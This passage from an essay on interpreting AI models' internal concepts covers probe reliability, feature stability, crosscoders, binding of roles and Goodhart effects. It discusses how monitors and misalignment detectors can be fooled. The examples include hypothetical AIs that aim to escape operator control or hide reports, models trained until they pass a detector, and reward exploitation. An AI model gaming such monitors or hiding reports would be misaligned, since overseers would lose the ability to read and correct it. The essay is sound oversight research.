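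A more targeted approach is to guess what else a probe might be detecting, then look for cases where that differs from the intended concept. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier truth and deception probes this way. They suspected the probes might be detecting likely wording, agreement with the character the model was playing, or obedience to instructions. To test for obedience, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the probes' scores for "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which follows the instruction but is wrong.

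On Llama 3.3 70B, every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. On the obedience test, all but one scored below 0.4, so they tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as the truthful one. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, including examples where the system prompt demanded a false answer. It scored 1.000 on all three tests, as expected given its training. More impressively, it scored 0.976 at telling true statements from false ones when the prompt told the model to play characters such as a flat-earther, which the probe's training data did not include.

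A search like this rules out only the rival concepts that someone has thought of. On another model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 with the characters, so it must have been detecting something else. The researchers expect to find more such confusions. They also tested only single exchanges, so they don't know what happens over a long conversation.

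A verifier could also train several probes that pass the same tests and look for inputs on which they disagree, without having to name a rival concept. Comparing Jayabahu's two Llama probes this way would have revealed their ambiguity. The verifier would still need to know the right answer for those inputs, and the method would miss any mistake that all the probes shared.

Interventions help less in choosing between labels. In Jayabahu's game, one direction identified the truth perfectly in the reward-trained Gemma model, but adding it to the activations made at most 2 in 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a version that had only been told to lie, the direction that was worse at identifying the truth influenced the answers more. Ying and colleagues likewise found that directions specific to one domain usually made a smaller Llama model favour correct answers slightly more, while the general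 direction made it favour them slightly less.

A verifier who chooses between labels by steering alone could pick the less accurate one. If steering has no effect, the model may not use the direction, or the steering may have been too weak. Seeing the predicted effect supports the label only for the kinds of input the verifier tried.

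## Whether a translation survives further training and long conversations

A test shows at most that a label fits one component, found by one tool, in one model and in the situations the verifier tried. The label may no longer apply if running the tool again on the same model produces different components, or if further training changes the model's weights. Even if the weights stay fixed, the model may use the same component differently as a conversation goes on.

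### Running the tool again

A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers, which are set by an arbitrary value called the seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and changed only the seed. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature whose direction was within about 45 degrees of it, which is close in a space with so many dimensions. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that figure. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

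Removing the features that hardly ever recurred did less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable features, even when the team removed four times as many because they were active less often. The features that hardly ever recurred also tended to respond to spelling rather than meaning. Automatic labels mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable features.

The unstable features did not recur individually, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, or *subspace*, in every run. Two surveyors could likewise cover the same field with grids set at different angles, and a name for a line on one grid would fit no line on the other. Considerable overlap between runs would be expected by chance, however, because the subspace had an effective size of about 60% of the whole space's dimensions.

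A verifier can avoid much of this problem by checking that a feature recurs across runs before labelling it. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs and built new autoencoders from the most repeatable features. After brief further training, the new autoencoders reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Recurrence doesn't show that a label is right, though, since every run could share the same bias.

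### Crosscoders

Separate autoencoders are even harder to compare when the model itself has changed. A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning one set of features for several models, or for several checkpoints (saved copies of one model from different points in training). Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, define it roughly as follows. If *h_c* is the activation that checkpoint *c* produces for some input, then

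*z = max(0, Σ_c E_c h_c + b)*,  *ĥ_c = D_c z + b_c*.

The list *z* records how active each feature is and is the same for every checkpoint. The matrix *D_c* gives each feature a separate vector in each checkpoint. Training penalises long vectors, so a feature's vector shrinks almost to zero in checkpoints that don't use it. Changes in the vector's length therefore show when a feature appears or disappears, and the angle between its vectors in different checkpoints shows how far its direction has rotated.

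Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia language models. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Directions from before that step were almost perpendicular to those from after it, so a probe fitted in the first 1% of training would be useless later. After step 1,000, most features lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints, and their directions changed slowly.

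Bayazit and colleagues found that a model's features kept changing after its performance had levelled off. A Pythia model with a billion parameters matched verbs to their subjects with over 90% accuracy from 4 billion to 286 billion tokens of training. Over that period, some features that responded to word fragments, such as the "-ans" in "vans", lost influence on this task, while features for whole grammatical classes, such as prepositions, gained it. A steady test score is therefore poor evidence that a model's concepts have stayed the same.

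A crosscoder can also miss a change that matters to translation. Suppose that halfway through training, a "dog" feature starts responding to foxes at dusk. Because *z* is the same for every checkpoint, the crosscoder can't represent this as one feature that now responds to more inputs. It has to add a separate feature for the foxes or reconstruct some inputs badly.

Crosscoders are also biased towards features that both models share, because those reduce the reconstruction error most. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model. On simulated data, this recovered more of the concepts that only one model had but also produced more false alarms. Comparing a Llama model with a Qwen model, they found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen. They also used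 the shared features to convert a direction for flattery from Llama's activations to Qwen's, where it had a similar effect. This suggests some translations can carry over even between models with different designs.

The bias is worse when fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) has a narrow aim, because the changes are rare and contribute little to the error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations. In ten fine-tuned models, this method found features that strengthened or weakened the trained behaviour when the researchers steered with them.

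### Reusing old probes and labels

A verifier would rather reuse a probe than train a new one after every update. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes for harmful requests could be reused. The training prompts included pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words alone weren't enough to identify the harmful requests. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots. Each probe was then applied unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

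In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out types of prompt from the same collection, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources. A probe's score is *w · h + b*, so changes in *h* at right angles to *w* don't affect it. In the models trained on written reasoning, directions for unrelated distinctions, such as whether a prompt began with "How", turned by similar amounts. The angle alone is therefore not a reliable test of whether a label still works.

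However, AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks cases, and a monitor also needs a threshold. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the base models and 38–68% in the models trained on written reasoning. The ranking therefore held up better than the threshold after the further training. The false alarms in the base models also show that "harmful" was an imperfect label from the start, because the probes partly detected whether a request sounded harmful.

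How well a probe works after further training may also depend on the topic of the question. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that probes trained on base models often did about as well on chat models as probes trained on the chat models themselves, but did clearly worse on some kinds of question, such as those about political figures.

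Labels for individual features may be more fragile. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders trained on base models to the corresponding chat models and found that reconstruction became only 7–9% worse. But on the 13–17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. The old features could still describe the new activations, but many were active on different inputs, so their labels might no longer fit. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* likewise reports that fine-tuning for reasoning repurposes some existing features and suppresses others.

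*From Weights to Features* (2026) and *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) both describe monitoring such changes by freezing an autoencoder trained on the original model and measuring how far its features move during later training. A verifier can use this to find which labels to recheck, but not to work out what the new labels should be.

### Reading the difference between two models

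Another approach is to subtract the original model's activation from the new model's on the same text,

*δ = h_new − h_old*,

and interpret the result. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) averaged *δ* over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, converting the average into likely words gave "Culinary". An AI investigator with access to such results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only question the models.

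These traces may be unusually easy to read. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of them, and Minder and colleagues warn that models trained on one narrow subject may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used the verbaliser from a natural language autoencoder to describe *δ* in sentences. The verbaliser had only received single activations before, so they first tested whether it could handle arithmetic on them. When they added and subtracted the activations for three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", it named the expected fourth word 80–87% of the time. It also named the secret word from *δ* for most models trained to hide one, even at positions before the user's prompt began. But it mentioned "book" for nearly every model,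 so a mention of "book" was not evidence that a model was hiding that word.

The method was less successful with a broader change. Three models had become generally misaligned after training on bad advice. An AI investigator using the verbaliser's text scored an average of 2.67 out of 5 for identifying that training, compared with 3.55 using Minder and colleagues' method and 1.80 when it could only question the models.

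Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested whether an autoencoder trained on the original model could reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations. After light fine-tuning, it did about as well as before on three of the four models, but noticeably worse on the largest. After one model was trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, the old autoencoder was unusable. Light fine-tuning also moved activations three to five times as far on prompts related to the fine-tuning topic as on neutral ones, so a verifier who rechecks a translation only on neutral prompts will underestimate how much the activations have changed.

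### Reversals within a conversation

A model's use of a direction can change without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with each answer already filled in, and trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. To follow the probe through a conversation, they added up the differences between its scores for the two answers to each question,

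*margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]*,

where *φ* is the probe's score, *aᵢ⁺* the factual answer to question *qᵢ* and *aᵢ⁻* the other one. A negative margin means that the probe generally ranks the false answers higher.

The margin became negative after a short exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day" and the model gave two reversed answers. A similar probe for ethics also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the directions tracked whichever answer the situation called for, so they trained a more robust factuality probe on data that included opposite-day examples.

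They then inserted scripted conversations into the model's context. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In another, an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The sturdier probe still ranked answers to general questions correctly, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. But it reversed its rankings on questions about the topic under discussion, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences). After the chakra conversation, the model's own accuracy on chakra questions also fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

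The effect of steering could also reverse. Steering along a direction that normally made the model more likely to answer "yes" made that answer less likely after the chakra conversation, though not after the one about consciousness. The probe's reversals were weaker in a smaller Gemma model and almost absent in the smallest. The study covered few conversations and did not establish what causes the reversals.

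Lampinen and colleagues favor the explanation that the model's representations follow the role it is playing, over a change in its beliefs about chakras. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's ranking switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking, which would be odd if the model's underlying knowledge were changing. Fictional stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to take part.

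If they are right, a better label for the direction might be "true according to the current role". This label would agree with "factual" in an empty conversation, where the role is a truthful assistant. The two would also agree on facts about sound, which a believer in chakras has no reason to deny. The direction would have kept the same meaning throughout, and the original label would have been wrong from the start.

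### What to check after an update

After each update, a verifier would need to establish five things again:

1. Whether each label still separates the right cases, using labelled examples rather than the angle between old and new directions.
2. Where to set the threshold.
3. Which cases the concept now covers, especially in the subjects of the new training.
4. Whether the concept still affects behaviour in the same way, including late in long conversations.
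5. Whether the model has gained a concept that none of the old labels describes.

After heavy retraining, it may be easier to start the translation again.

If a concept now responds differently to some cases, the verifier also has to find out whether the concept has changed or only the model's beliefs about those cases. Suppose a hospital's AI has an internal concept labelled "consent", and after an update the concept is no longer active when patients sign on a tablet. The model may have changed its beliefs because it learned that tablet signatures are often forged, or the concept itself may have changed to require a signature on paper.

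One test is to give both versions the facts on which they might disagree. The verifier could describe a patient who understood the request, felt no pressure and personally signed the tablet. If the concept becomes active in both versions, the difference was probably one of belief. If it stays inactive in the new version, the concept has probably changed. The verifier can check that the direction still works at all by using cases that the update gave the model no reason to reconsider, such as ordinary paper signatures. Lampinen and colleagues used questions about sound for the same purpose.

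The test depends on the model accepting the description. A version of the model that distrusts every tablet signature may also doubt the statement that this one is genuine, and that doubt would keep its concept inactive. The verifier could look for a separate representation of whether the signature is genuine, but would have to translate that representation too.

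## Reading goals whose concepts stand in relations

Suppose a verifier has a correct, up-to-date label for every concept an AI uses, and finds that four concepts are active whenever the AI makes plans: "user", "believes", "safe" and "bring about". The AI's goal might be to make the user safe, to make the user believe they are safe, or to make the user safe only if the user believes it. An AI with the second goal could achieve it by falsely reassuring the user. The verifier can't work out from the labels alone which goal the AI has, because the goals differ in how the concepts are related.

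### What a list of concepts leaves out

Each row of this table contains two contents that a list of active concepts would not distinguish.

| What the list omits | One content | Another with the same concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Who does what to whom | The operator can overrule the system | The system can overrule the operator |
| What a negation applies to | Tell the doctor, not the patient | Tell the patient, not the doctor |
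| Scope of "every" and "some" | Every ward has some doctor on call | Some doctor is on call for every ward |
| Direction of a condition | If the alarm sounds, stop the machine | If the machine stops, sound the alarm |
| Order in time | Ask the patient, then operate | Operate, then ask the patient |
| Attitude | The system wants prices to fall | The system expects prices to fall |

Adding "not", "every" and "if" to the dictionary doesn't help much, because the verifier also needs to know what each of them applies to.

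Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which looks for the concepts a system uses, from *propositional interpretability*, which looks for its attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the user is safe". A system can believe a proposition, want it to be true, give it a probability, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

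Chalmers proposes building a *thought logging* system, which would list an AI's propositional attitudes as they change. During a chess game, part of the log might look like this:

- Goal: win the game.
- Judgement, with probability 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.
- Action: move the queen to f8.

No log could record all of a system's attitudes, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the most significant attitudes or only the active ones. Active attitudes are in a network's activations, while inactive ones are in its weights, so a log of active attitudes could miss a goal that only a rare trigger activates.

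Chalmers finds existing tools useful but incomplete. Probes can test whole propositions. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used them to test statements about a small world described in text, such as whether a chest contained a key. But standard probes need separate training for each proposition, and the researcher must already know when it is true. It is also unclear how to extend them from beliefs to goals without independent information about what the system wants. Sparse autoencoders can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but Chalmers rules out that every proposition has its own feature. Some features may not be concepts the model uses. A feature labelled "sycophancy" is active when a model flatters someone, but a model can flatter without having a concept of flattery.

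### Whether networks think in propositions

One objection is that propositions may not be a network's natural units. Suppose one network stores "*p* or *q*" and looks it up, while another stores only *p* and works out "*p* or *q*" when asked. Both would appear in a thought log as believing "*p* or *q*". But if researchers erased *p*, only the second network's answer would change, so the log omits something they need to predict behaviour.

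Chalmers replies that beliefs and goals can help explain a system even if they aren't basic parts of its design, as may be true of people. He counts map-like representations as propositional in a broad sense, because they can be accurate or inaccurate, and he accepts that describing the algorithm will often predict behaviour better. His reply is a good defence of stating goals as propositions, since a verifier can't approve a goal without some statement of what it would bring about. But it doesn't show that every network's goals can be accurately stated this way.

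### Binding concepts to roles

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks provided no good explanation of structured thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts, like sentences, have parts in different positions. But a network that only switched on units for "John", "loves" and "Mary" would be in the same state for both thoughts. They also argued that a network with structured representations would merely be one way of building a symbolic system.

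The difficulty also affects the common view of an activation as a sum of concept directions, because the order of addition makes no difference. Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990, the *tensor product representation*. It gives each concept a vector *f*, gives each role a vector *r*, and combines them as

*h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …*

The product *f ⊗ r* is a table containing every number in *f* multiplied by every number in *r*. For example, let "model" be (1, 2) and "user" be (3, 1), and let the roles "deceiver" and "deceived" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding the two concepts gives (4, 3) whoever deceives whom. The tensor products give different results:

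| | Deceiver column | Deceived column |
|---|---|---|
| Model deceives user, first row | 1 | 3 |
| Model deceives user, second row | 2 | 1 |
| User deceives model, first row | 3 | 1 |
| User deceives model, second row | 1 | 2 |

The first column for "model deceives user" is (1, 2), which represents "model". A real network could mix the columns so that no number belonged to only one role. A linear calculation could still separate the columns if the role vectors were independent and the mixing lost no information.

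McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks have this structure. They fitted a tensor product equation to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI language model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They then replaced the model's own activations for each problem with the equation's output. With the best set of roles, average accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own. They also made 31 kinds of edit, which produced the intended answer 90% of the time on average. One kind, which worked 98% of the time, moved an adjective from the object to the subject, so that the model treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

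A network could instead have an unrelated concept for each combination, such as "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object". To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when fitting equations to smaller networks and to several language models. The equations generally predicted the missing combinations well above chance, which they could not have done if each combination had its own unrelated concept.

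These results answer much of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but they cover only some of the relations in the first table. The logic task used "all", "some" and "no", but only one per premise, so it didn't test scope. An equation can also leave much of an activation unexplained. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted similar equations to simple sentences with a subject, verb and object. The equations explained over 90% of the variance in models designed to represent whole sentences, but for the language models tested, Zhang and McCoy report only that the figure was "over 60%".

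McCoy and colleagues also found that relations are harder to locate than concepts. They could usually change which word the model had read by editing the activations at that word alone, but when they changed a word's role, accuracy dropped substantially unless they edited other words' activations too. A verifier who inspects only one word's activations may therefore identify a concept correctly but miss its role.

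The roles also need translating. In the simplest sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", the subject is always the second word, so "subject" and "second word" fit the activations equally well. When McCoy and colleagues varied the grammar, positions in the sentence fitted the activations at the final full stop much better than grammatical roles did. On GPT-OSS's six tasks, however, roles specific to each task fitted best.

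### Binding in language models

Researchers had already found a simpler method of binding in language models. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B texts that said, for example, that Alice's home was the French capital and Bob's was the Thai capital, without naming either city. They proposed that the model adds a matching tag to each person and country,

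*person k = f(person) + b(k)*,  *country k = f(country) + b′(k)*,

where the vectors *b(k)* and *b′(k)* mark members of the same pair. When they swapped the tags on the two countries, accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 99% to 0%, because the model now gave the other person's city. Swapping the tags on both people and countries restored it to 97%. Random vectors had almost no effect.

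Later studies complicated this account. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked questions such as "Who loves pie?" A model can find the answer by its position in the list, by looking for the name paired with "pie", or by following a direct pointer to "Ann". In lists of 20 groups, position explained only about 20% of the models' behaviour for groups in the middle. A combination of all three mechanisms had 95% agreement with the models' predictions. A verifier who developed a binding test on lists of two or three items could therefore mistake position for the whole mechanism.

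Models also have to keep track of several relations for each person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts that gave, for example, each person's birthplace and current home. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, two to five dimensions of the activations were enough to identify the person and relation each city belonged to. The cities formed a rough grid, with people along one direction and relations along the other. Moving a city's activation out of its cell made the model less likely to give that city as the answer. However, the researchers labelled the grid by order of mention, so a cell means something like "second person, second relation", and a verifier would still have to find out that the second relation is "lives in".

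### Probes that produce propositions

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) uses binding to read whole statements. For a text about Greg the nurse and Laura the physicist, one probe finds names and another finds occupations. The method then compares the words in a *binding subspace*, where words that belong together have similar activations, and outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). The probes were trained on simple English templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They remained accurate in three settings where the model's answers did not, including one where hidden instructions in the text misled the model.

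This method does not require a new probe for every combination of name and occupation, although Chalmers notes that it is still far from open-ended. The example is also easy, because only Greg can be the worker and only "nurse" can be the job. In "the model deceives the user", either could be the deceiver, and a similarity score shows only that the two belong together, not which one deceives the other. The output also has no nesting, but the goal of making the user believe they are safe contains one proposition inside another.

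Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested the harder case on J-space, the part of an activation that the Jacobian lens can put into words. They wrote 2,400 sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor, and trained probes to identify who did what to whom. They varied word order and grammar so that the person who acted didn't always come first.

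| What the probe read, at the end of the sentence | Accuracy in three models |
|---|---|
| Full activation | 97.5–98.9% |
| Activation without its J-space part | 94.9–98.4% |
| Random subspace of the same size as J-space | 58.9–64.3% |
| J-space | 57.3–58.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. A monitor that relied on J-space could therefore show "model", "user" and "deceive" without reliably showing who was deceiving whom, even though the full activation contained that information.

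But a verifier couldn't simply use the full-activation probes instead. When Dawlah and colleagues trained them on two pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, and tested them on a third, accuracy fell to about 28%. Probes that read the activation at the word naming the person did better, but reached only 59–64%. The high scores show that the activations contain information about roles, but not that the probes found a general way to read it. J-space may also matter more than its low scores suggest, because in one of the three models, removing J-space's ten most active directions at the word naming the person cut accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74%.

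### How one wrong relation reverses a goal

Suppose a verifier trains a role probe on sentences such as "The operator overrules the system", in which whoever acts always comes first. The probe may learn to detect who comes first instead of who acts, and tests on similar sentences would not reveal the error. If an AI then represents its goal in the form "the operator is overruled by the system", the probe would identify the operator as the one who overrules. The labels "operator", "system" and "overrule" would all be correct, but the verifier would approve an AI that was trying to escape human control, believing it was trying to preserve it. Including passive sentences in the tests, as Dawlah and colleagues did, would expose this particular mistake.

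Even if the verifier has the roles right, they still have to establish that the AI wants this outcome and isn't just predicting it. The binding experiments don't help, because they covered statements and problems in the prompt, not the model's own goals. According to a principle Chalmers describes, a system wants something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. A verifier could therefore change what the AI believes about the effects of its actions and see whether its choices change to match.

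For example, suppose an AI can send a report through channel A or channel B, and chooses A. If it wants the operator to see the report and believes that only A reaches the operator, it should switch to B when the verifier reverses that belief. An AI that merely expects the operator to see the report has no such reason to switch. But an AI that wants to hide the report, and believes that only B reaches the operator, would also choose A at first and switch when its belief was reversed. To tell the AI that wants the report seen from the one that wants it hidden, the verifier has to know which channel each believes reaches the operator. A verifier that misread this relation could mistake an AI that hides reports for one that delivers them.

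## What goes wrong when a translation is nearly right

Misreading a relation can make a goal look like its opposite, but many translation mistakes are smaller. A verifier's description might match the AI's real goal except for a slight error. The harm from that error depends on how people use the translation. They might read one model's goal, keep or discard models based on the readings, or train a model until its reading is good.

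### Reading, selecting and training

The essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares the last two uses with an example. Suppose 10% of the available ways of training an AI produce an aligned model. A test, which here could be a translation of the model's goal, passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing the test. A verifier who reads a single model then has a 9% chance of being falsely reassured. If developers instead discard every model that fails and try another training method until one passes, the model they keep has a 50% chance of being misaligned, because each new model is as likely to be misaligned and pass as to be aligned and pass. The test is as accurate as before, but the developers have discarded the failures, which include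 most of the misaligned models.

The essay predicts a worse result if developers penalise failing the test during training. About 90% of the time, they would end up with a misaligned model that passes. This assumes that a tiny change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, so training makes that change instead of the larger one needed to align the model. The essay says that this is an intuition about training and can't be calculated. It compares using the test without the penalty to looking for a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a phrase. Adding the penalty is like putting up a poster that offers money to anyone who can say the phrase in French, because people who don't speak French can then look up the answer.

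A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that the odds of alignment after a pass depend on two things:

*odds after passing = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds before the test*.

Training on the test may reduce the ratio in brackets from 9 to 1, but it may also improve the odds before the test, for instance by shaping a model's values before it can fake the answer. In the example above, training would do better than selection if it raised the share of aligned models above 50%. Training on a translation can therefore be worthwhile, but developers would need another way to check whether it had worked.

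### Choosing the best of *n* plans

The example treats the reading as a pass or a fail, but a translated goal can also give every plan a score. Suppose a hospital's AI considers *n* plans and carries out the one with the highest score,

*U = V + X*,

where *V* is the plan's real value to patients and *X* is the translation's error. Let *V* follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, independently of the error. We can compare two translations.

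- **Thin-tailed error.** The translation misjudges every plan slightly. *X* follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the typical error is about 0.3, and only about one plan in 16,000 is off by more than 1.6.
- **Heavy-tailed error.** The translation is exactly right about 999 plans in 1,000 and overrates the other by at least 10. It overrates a quarter of these exceptions by more than 20 and 1% of them by more than 100, so that *P(X > x) = 0.001 × (10/x)²* for *x* above 10. The average error is only 0.02.

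The table gives the average real value of the chosen plan.

| Plans compared | No error | Thin-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 |

The thin-tailed error reduces the value by about 7%, no matter how many plans the AI compares. Even without any error, the value rises slowly as the number of plans grows, because the best of *n* draws from a bell curve averages at most √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this standard result to bound what any selection method can achieve.

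The heavy-tailed error does little harm when there are only 100 plans to choose from, because there is a 90% chance that the translation overrates none of them. Among 10,000 plans it overrates about ten, and one of those almost always gets the highest score. That plan's score comes mainly from the error, so its real value is hardly better than that of a plan picked at random. A verifier who checked the translation on 1,000 random plans would have a 37% chance of finding no mistake.

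The same arithmetic applies if the AI pursues its own goal, *U*, and the verifier misreads it as *V*. So even a single reading can mislead badly if the AI searches through many plans.

### When optimisation is useless and when it is harmful

These results are examples of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, where optimisation keeps helping because the real goal has a heavier tail than the error.

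The heavy-tailed hospital example shows the weak form of Goodhart's law, because the AI ends up with average plans. It would show the strong form if the translation mostly overrated bad plans. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies errors that depend on the goal in this way. In one of its cases, the largest errors go with the lowest real values, so optimisation drives the real value towards zero, its minimum. A thinner-tailed error makes the value fall faster in that case, so a verifier needs to know which plans the translation misjudges as well as how badly.

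### Features the translation leaves out

A translation may also omit something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a person who values several attributes of the world and an AI whose goal includes only some of them. In one example, a system recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but the system's goal includes only two of these. The total value rises at first, then falls below where it started, whichever two the goal includes.

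They prove that pursuing any fixed, incomplete goal can eventually make the person worse off without limit. The theorem assumes that:

- the person's utility rises with every attribute;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so that raising one indefinitely means lowering another;
- such trades eventually stop being worthwhile for the person;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage;
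- the AI pursues its goal as far as it can.

The last two assumptions are strong. A hospital AI that only schedules appointments can't reduce patients' privacy indefinitely, and may stop long before the losses outweigh the gains. The theorem also covers only attributes that the translation leaves out, so it doesn't apply to a translation that includes every attribute but weights them slightly wrong.

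### Small average errors and limits on drift

In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues studied a related problem in reward functions learned from data. They proved that if the data cover every possible action, a small enough average error guarantees a small loss after optimisation. But how small the error must be depends on the data, and for any given average error, some realistic datasets allow a large loss. In the heavy-tailed translation, for example, an average error of 0.02 is compatible with an error of 20 on one plan in 1,000.

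Developers often try to prevent such losses by keeping the trained model close to a reference model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a learned reward, they subtract from that reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the reward has a heavy tail. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, and the real value hardly improves if it has a thin tail.

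Making a few extremely overrated outputs slightly more common raises the average score with little divergence from the reference model. With the heavy-tailed error above, the reference model produces an output scoring over 1,000 about once in 10 million attempts. Raising that to once in 1,000 adds at least 1 to the average score, for a divergence of only about 0.008. Adding 1 by improving the outputs, which means shifting the whole bell curve of *V*, requires a divergence of 0.5, about 60 times as much. The penalty on divergence therefore favours exploiting the error.

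This result holds even if the error and the real value are not independent, but it proves only that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds one depends on how the training unfolds. They also prove a more hopeful result. If the real value has no upper limit and is independent of the error, and both have thin tails, then the real value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

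It matters whether the error is independent of *V*. In a counterexample from the paper, *V* follows the usual bell curve, and the error is zero except for mediocre plans, those with *V* between −1 and 1, where it has a standard deviation of 2. The error has a thin tail and averages zero at every level of *V*. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from overrated mediocre plans, so the average value of the selected plans falls back to zero.

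The team sampled rewards from two open reward models and found mostly thin tails. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards and found none that would let a model cheat easily. However, they note that in earlier research, real performance declined as models optimised small reward models, and they suspect that those reward models' errors depended on the real value.

### An accidental experiment at Google

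The nearest observed case involves a model's written reasoning, so it is only an analogy for translating activations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any production model.

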